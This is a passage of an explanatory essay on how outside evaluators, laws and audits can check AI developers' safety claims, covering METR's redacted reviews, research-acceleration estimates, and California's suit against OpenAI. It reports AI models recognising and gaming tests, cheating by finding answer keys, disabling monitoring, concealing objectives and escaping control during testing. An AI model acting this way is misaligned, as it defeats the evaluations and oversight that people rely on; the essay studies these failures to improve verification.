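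METR also held back some unflattering claims when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Any careful reviewer would drop a weak, irrelevant claim, but METR may have applied this test more strictly to criticism than to praise. That would tilt the report slightly in the companies' favour even if every remaining sentence were true. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing a problem that no reader could have discovered. A reader commented under the report that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need the evaluation.

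In October METR published another review, under older and stricter terms, of the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback but changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

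A veto over publication can matter even if it is unused, because the public might never find out if a company did use it. Suppose 30 of 100 reviews are critical, and companies block half of those and none of the favourable ones. The public then sees 85 reviews, of which 15, or 18%, are critical. Together, these reviews give too favourable a picture, even though each may be honest. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a METR review, and in May METR (2026) was free to call the company's evidence on automated research inadequate.

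On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

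| METR's report | What METR saw | What the company could do | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, four companies | Internal models with raw reasoning, and private information | Leave silently or redact private information | Some supporting details, mostly without a note |
| October 20, misalignment at Anthropic | The internal version of one risk report | Redact anything or block publication | Nothing |
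| November 5, pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Redact private information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October 20 review, even though it had the most power over that review. It removed the most from the November report, for which METR had seen far more information. This makes sense because an evaluator that sees only a written risk report learns few secrets worth redacting. As evaluators get more access, a right to redact private information can cover more of the evidence, so a company that loses its veto may lose less control than it seems.

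### How fast was Anthropic's research speeding up?

In its November report, METR tried to measure whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the project. It ran from mid-August to late October, so most of the work took place before the company announced employee-like access. The project took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

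METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 2 would mean that a year now brings as much progress on the index as two years did before.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
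|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The choice of method affects the estimate about as much as chance does. METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's conclusion also covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which sounds much broader.

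METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without it. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI would account for 0.24 of the extra 0.3. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But it thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

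An acceleration factor of 2 would meet Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but 1.3 would not. METR therefore had good reason to call it only "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold.

Readers can't retrace most of this reasoning. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not describe some of the withheld items clearly without revealing them.

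Hiding the evidence matters more because it was hard to interpret; METR could hardly have misread a few decisive numbers. METR explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project thought that progress had roughly doubled. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether they would have sided with the minority.

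The report still led many people to expect transformative AI sooner, Mowshowitz wrote, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He thought simple extrapolation could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. This is a lot to conclude from a summary of hidden evidence, although he also found METR's estimate consistent with the public signs.

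METR's estimate of "about twice, perhaps 1.3 or 3 times" is much better for settling a forecast than Anthropic's August statement of "not yet by a factor of 2". METR gave a range, explained how the answer changed with the method, and had no products to sell. Anthropic had mixed interests, since evidence of fast progress appeals to investors but also attracts regulators. But Anthropic supplied nearly all the private data, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's result is therefore an outside review of a developer's evidence, which is weaker than an independent rerun.

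### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

An accurate, public evaluation could still change nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

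They then kept the 211 findings that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer, where the problem might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding.

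The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers did little more. Of the 211 problems, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one of these involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on more than 14% of the significant risks, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 risks counted as having no response, the true response rate would be about 57%. An evaluator may also warn a company about a problem before a release and never publish it because the company solved it. And public reports may be a biased sample when companies can redact or block some of them.

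The study is stronger evidence about what outsiders can confirm. If a company doesn't say what it changed, nobody can rerun the test to see whether the change worked, and later evaluators may waste time looking for the same flaw. This could be easy to fix, because a company could often say it had added a safeguard in response to a finding without explaining how the safeguard works. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response and follow-up would help. Legally required audits could include these procedures.

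Evaluators can also help in ways that such a count would miss, because preparing material for them can lead a developer to check its own files. Anthropic's first search for real break-ins by Claude overlooked a set of test records that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR, which had not found anything at that point. The overlooked records included a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

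### What access does not solve

Even an evaluator that sees everything may misjudge a model that recognises tests, because the model may behave better in a test than in real use. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as one limitation of its case that this may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of situations of a certain kind, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only 1% of tests. An evaluator who runs 100 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Running 10,000 tests would give a precise estimate of 1%, which is a tenth of the true rate. The evaluator needs more realistic tests or, better still, records of the model's behaviour in real use.

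Access helps with this problem but does not solve it. An evaluator who can read a model's raw reasoning may find comments that a task looks artificial, and one who can read internal usage logs can see how the model behaves on real tasks. But a model might recognise a test without any sign of this in its reasoning, and the logs cover only situations that have already arisen.

Cheating is easier to see but hard to score. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating spoiled METR's pre-release evaluation (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert hours, that the model completes half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert 16 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

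To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simplified version of the curve shows why cheating matters. Assume that the odds of success halve whenever the tasks get twice as long. Then

H = t × (successes / failures)

where t is the length of the tasks and H is the horizon. Now suppose a model attempts 40 tasks of 16 hours each. It solves 20 honestly, fails 8, and cheats on the other 12, for example by finding the answer key.

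| How the evaluator counts cheating | Successes and failures | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 20 and 20 | 16 hours |
| Not at all, dropping those tasks | 20 and 8 | 40 hours |
| As success | 32 and 8 | 64 hours |

The same 40 attempts give horizons that differ by a factor of four, and none of the three ways of counting cheating is clearly right. Treating cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Treating it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping the tasks where it cheated is fair only if the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones, and a model may well cheat most when it can't otherwise solve the task.

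Better access would not settle this. An evaluator needs to read the transcripts to find out which attempts were dishonest, but they don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. The best solution is to repair the test and run it again, but an evaluator may not have time to do that before a release. A forecasting question about a model's time horizon should therefore state how to score attempts in which the model cheated.

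Very long horizons are also hard to measure because people have to build and time the tasks. If the longest tasks take 30 hours, a 200-hour horizon is an extrapolation from the curve, and a small change in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot. METR has published a research note on how much such assumptions affect its results.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded to the news of METR's access by pointing out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Evaluators need to know what to look for, because a small team that can open every file in a large company will read very few of them.

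### Should the evidence be public?

In September 2026, as calls grew for evaluators to verify companies' safety promises, Ajeya Cotra objected in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this was premature. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argued that people can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are usually too vague for that, and no company makes a set of public claims that covers all the important questions.

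Researchers also have no settled way to measure the risk. Companies report scores on tests of whether a model is aligned (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), but training may have just taught the model to do well on such tests. An auditor could therefore confirm the scores without learning whether the model is safe. For this reason, Cotra wants companies and evaluators to produce much more concrete evidence first, with evaluators forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them, as scientists do.

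She also wants them to publish as much of this evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. She expects three benefits:

1. Companies would learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents.
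2. Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. They have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, and would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
3. People could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

The last point matters most to anyone who uses an evaluator's report to settle a claim. If the evidence stays secret, a company can seek out a lenient evaluator, and the public can judge the report only by the evaluator's reputation.

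Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code used to analyse the transcripts. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. METR's report on Anthropic's research, published six weeks after her post, fell far short of that standard because of its redactions.

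Her argument is strongest for broad judgements about future risk. Companies also make narrower claims, such as that a filter was running on a particular date, and an auditor with access to the records could check those today. Verification of these claims can therefore begin before the science is settled, although passing an audit of the filter wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

The main argument for confidential access is that evaluators would see much less without it. Few companies would share the raw reasoning of an unreleased model if they expected it to be published. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its stated reason for the November redactions can also be a safety concern, because details that help competitors catch up could speed up a race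 that Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow down. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, so readers can't tell the two motives apart.

Confidential access also makes evaluators a target for attackers, and a break-in could do more harm the more secrets an evaluator holds. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

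On November 27 the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That agreement adds little assurance, since the evidence came from Anthropic.

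The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied by letter the same day. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public report, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against this request, because sharing the material with a committee that keeps it secret would not speed up other developers. The members would probably need technical advisers to judge the evidence, but they could at least see how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR's summary was fair.

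## Can laws and audits make developers' statements reliable?

METR has to accept Anthropic's redactions because it works there by invitation. A prosecutor with a subpoena doesn't need the company's permission, and a legislature can require a company to let auditors in. The law can therefore make developers' statements more reliable by punishing false ones or giving outsiders a right to check them.

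### What a plaintiff has to show

| US law | What the plaintiff has to show | Who can sue | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the company's own safety framework | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | Mainly the attorney general and local prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and repayment |
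| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | An important claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | The FTC | Usually a binding order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Securities Act, for a share prospectus | An untrue or misleading statement of an important fact | People who bought the shares | The buyers' losses |

SB 53 is the only one of these laws written for AI, and it is narrow. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers statements about catastrophic risk, so an inflated score on a coding benchmark would not normally break it. A false statement is also legal if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. SB 53 also bars smaller developers of frontier models from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to large developers.

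Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. Penalties of up to $2,500 per violation can add up to large sums because courts have a lot of freedom in counting violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, which works out to about 240,000 violations.

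A false statement can cost a company far more under securities law than under SB 53, which sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If a company's prospectus contains an important false statement, buyers can recover their losses without showing that the company lied on purpose. If the company raised $10 billion and its share price then fell 10%, it could owe up to $1 billion. It can reduce that sum by proving that something else caused the fall.

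Many statements about AI risk are opinions, which are hard to prove false. But in a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if a company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. A company that called its risk "low" in a prospectus could be liable if it knew that its evidence was much weaker than investors would assume.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

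In February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. The company's framework required safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place.

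OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card. There, OpenAI explained that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, but conceded that it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was not ambiguous at all.

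The good-faith exception would not necessarily protect OpenAI. It covers what a company says about its framework. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the exception does not apply to it. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI may have broken the law even though it sincerely believed its own reading. But a court would first have to decide what the framework OpenAI wrote actually required.

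This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, which he considered a low bar. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

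### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state may have preferred these laws because it is doubtful that the attack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, and because the Unfair Competition Law has no general exception for good faith.

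The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI has admitted missing early signs of the attack, so much of the dispute will probably be about what it had promised.

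OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI also admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. If both figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the cases the company knew about.

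That is much lower than the 80% assumed in the earlier example of the four filters that an incident has to pass. With 34% instead, the share of all events that becomes public falls from 22% to

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.34 ≈ 0.10

It took an investigation to show how incomplete the public list was, though the other 50 or so incidents may have been minor, or OpenAI may still have been preparing to publish them. The investigation did not uncover everything. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

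### The other states and the FTC

At least eight other states had sued OpenAI in October under their own consumer-protection laws. These suits are mostly about harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT, but the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The claim about testing may be hard to prove, because people can reasonably disagree about what "adequate" means. A claim that OpenAI monitored its test environments is easier to check against its records.

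The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but gave no details (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. An anonymous source told Curi that the FTC wanted marketing materials and records on security incidents and safeguards, and that it planned to make top executives testify.

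Asking for both kinds of document lets investigators compare what a company told customers with what it knew. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those organisations include outside evaluators, the agency could see evidence that the evaluators had to leave out of their public reports.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus shows how a developer writes when investors can sue over a mistake. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".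 It added that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk, but rarely for including one that never happens, so lawyers tend to list everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing downplayed the danger considerably. In his reading, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem.

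The changes between versions of the prospectus are more informative. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A US appeals court ruled in 2021 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, may have done this with a security flaw it had already found. That may be why Anthropic admitted in the second version that it had already been late to notice an acceleration in its research.

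### Does liability make companies say less?

Developers can object that lawsuits will discourage disclosure, and the California case gives them some support. Bonta quotes OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone notes that the complaint mentions OpenAI's report that its agents had disabled monitoring. A competitor that published nothing has given prosecutors much less evidence to use.

Developers can have a weak incentive to report incidents, even when the law requires it. Suppose publishing an incident costs a developer $5 million on average in lawsuits and lost business. SB 53's maximum fine for hiding it is $1 million, so hiding it is cheaper even if the developer is certain to get caught. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum, according to the Assembly's analysis, *SB 53*. With that fine, publishing would be cheaper if the chance of getting caught was above 50%.

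This calculation leaves out the damage a company suffers when people learn that it hid something. Cruise's fines were small, but it lost its permits. The calculation also shows that liability for false statements works badly by itself, because a company can avoid the risk by saying nothing. The law therefore has to require disclosure too.

SB 53 makes developers' statements somewhat more reliable. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. The companies still decide how detailed the summaries are.

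Anthropic's prospectus suggests that compulsory statements can be more candid than voluntary ones. The prospectus, not a risk report, contained the company's first public statement that it had met its threshold for automated research. But the company may have changed its mind that week for other reasons, and it still did not reveal the evidence. Liability seems most likely to make developers add more caveats and make fewer specific claims, which would make their statements safer to believe but less useful for settling a forecast.

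### What an audit could establish

An auditor can check a developer's statement while people are still relying on it, whereas a court usually looks at it after something has gone wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and check whether the developer follows its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would need secure access to the insides of models, training processes, staff, and records of how the company uses computing power and makes decisions.

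How much an auditor could conclude depends on the AI Assurance Level (AAL):

| Level | What the auditor works with | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides, over a few weeks | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is right | The best current practice, proposed as a minimum |
| AAL-2 | More confidential material and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
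| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose a deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Even an AAL-2 audit could miss a determined fraud, but most of the problems described so far were not frauds. One of Anthropic's filters had a gap for eleven months without the company knowing, and an auditor who compared the filter's logs with the company's description might have found it.

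An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the US created for financial auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out such audits, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal.

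### Who can make a developer submit

California's legislature considered requiring annual audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the analysis of the earlier bill in *SB 53*. Legislators then dropped the requirement to reduce opposition.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028. AI has changed so much each year recently that the first audits may cover systems quite different from those legislators had in mind. Like the Midas Project, an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own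 framework also couldn't verify compliance with a rule that nobody can interpret.

The EU's AI Office can investigate without waiting for an audit. If the information it requests from a developer is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model's source code.

The Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaking the other rules. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. A false answer to the AI Office could therefore cost a developer much more than a false statement under SB 53. But the office has to ask the right question first, and few people there can test a frontier model.

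Developers have begun to ask for some of this oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in August, a year after lobbying against the bill. The article quotes an expert who thought stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who compared such a body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

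The comparison with FINRA, a private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers, is encouraging only if the AI body gets similar powers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees FINRA. A voluntary AI body could publish a bad result, but a developer could ignore it or leave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless somebody requires the companies to fix what the testers find. The Belfer Center's finding that companies had not publicly responded to 86% of significant risks supports her view.

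Car crash ratings show that a voluntary scheme can work if customers care about the result. When Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997, carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get the top score. A Volvo did so within months, and safety ratings became a selling point. Euro NCAP can also buy its test cars from ordinary dealers, so carmakers can't prepare a special version for the test. Testers can similarly use a normal customer account to test a released AI model, but they can't do this with a model that the developer keeps for itself.

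### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend financially on the companies they audit. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Many factories there must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for several changes at once:

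- Factories no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- A second team repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors.

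The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties.

The repeat readings probably worked as a deterrent even though they covered only a fifth of the total. An auditor who falsifies 10 readings has a chance of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

that the second team repeats at least one of them.

In an AI version of this system, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of the work. This looks promising for claims that records can settle, such as how many incidents a company logged or whether a filter was running. It would work much less well for a "low" risk rating, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk. Two honest AI auditors might disagree about the rating, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney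 can expect similar numbers.

AI has few developers and few qualified auditors, so random assignment would often send the same auditor back to the same company. The experiment changed several things at once, so policymakers can't tell from it which changes they could safely leave out. Still, if the law assigned auditors, evaluators such as METR would no longer need a company's permission for access.

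### Employees as a check on both

Employees can tell auditors and prosecutors where to look. SB 53's protection for staff who warn of a catastrophic danger is narrow, but the text in AGORA also protects covered employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53. An employee who knows that a risk report contains a materially false statement could therefore go to the attorney general without having to show that anyone is in danger.

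If the developer then punishes the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it monthly, and report to the company's directors quarterly.

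These special rules cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. Other employees who report legal violations can still rely on California's older whistleblower law. SB 53 offers no reward, whereas the federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. An engineer may therefore have a much stronger financial reason to report a false prospectus than a false system card.

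SB 53 also lists who a covered employee may safely report to: the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues. Outside auditors are not on the list, so an employee who tells one about a missing file can't count on this protection.

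## Which claims can be checked without trusting the developer?

Auditors, prosecutors and whistleblowers all need a developer's records. But anyone can check a few kinds of claim without those records, because the developer can publish the evidence. The clearest examples are in mathematics.

### A counterexample to check by hand

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who now works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another point using formulas that only add and multiply. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches the space around a point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can always be undone near any given point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be undone too, as *A digestion of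 the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains on Terence Tao's blog.

Baez (2026) gives the counterexample, which moves the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- 2x − x³z − 3x²y

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm. The rest is arithmetic. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 3xy + 4 and xy + 1 equal −1/2, so the new coordinates are

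9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4

−27/8 + 39/8 − 3/2 = 0

2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0

The map also sends (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Since it sends three points to the same place, the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms with the proof-checking program Isabelle that the map is a counterexample, but the arithmetic doesn't show who found it. The paper notes that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, could explain which terms appear in the formulas but not the numbers in front of them. Readers would have to ask the people involved how much guidance Fable needed.

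### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical statements and their proofs. Most proofs are far too long to check by hand, so a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it with other programs.

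Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially if an AI wrote it. The Lean community applied them to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, working with Claude, released that proof on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code.

1. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
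2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's. This can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.
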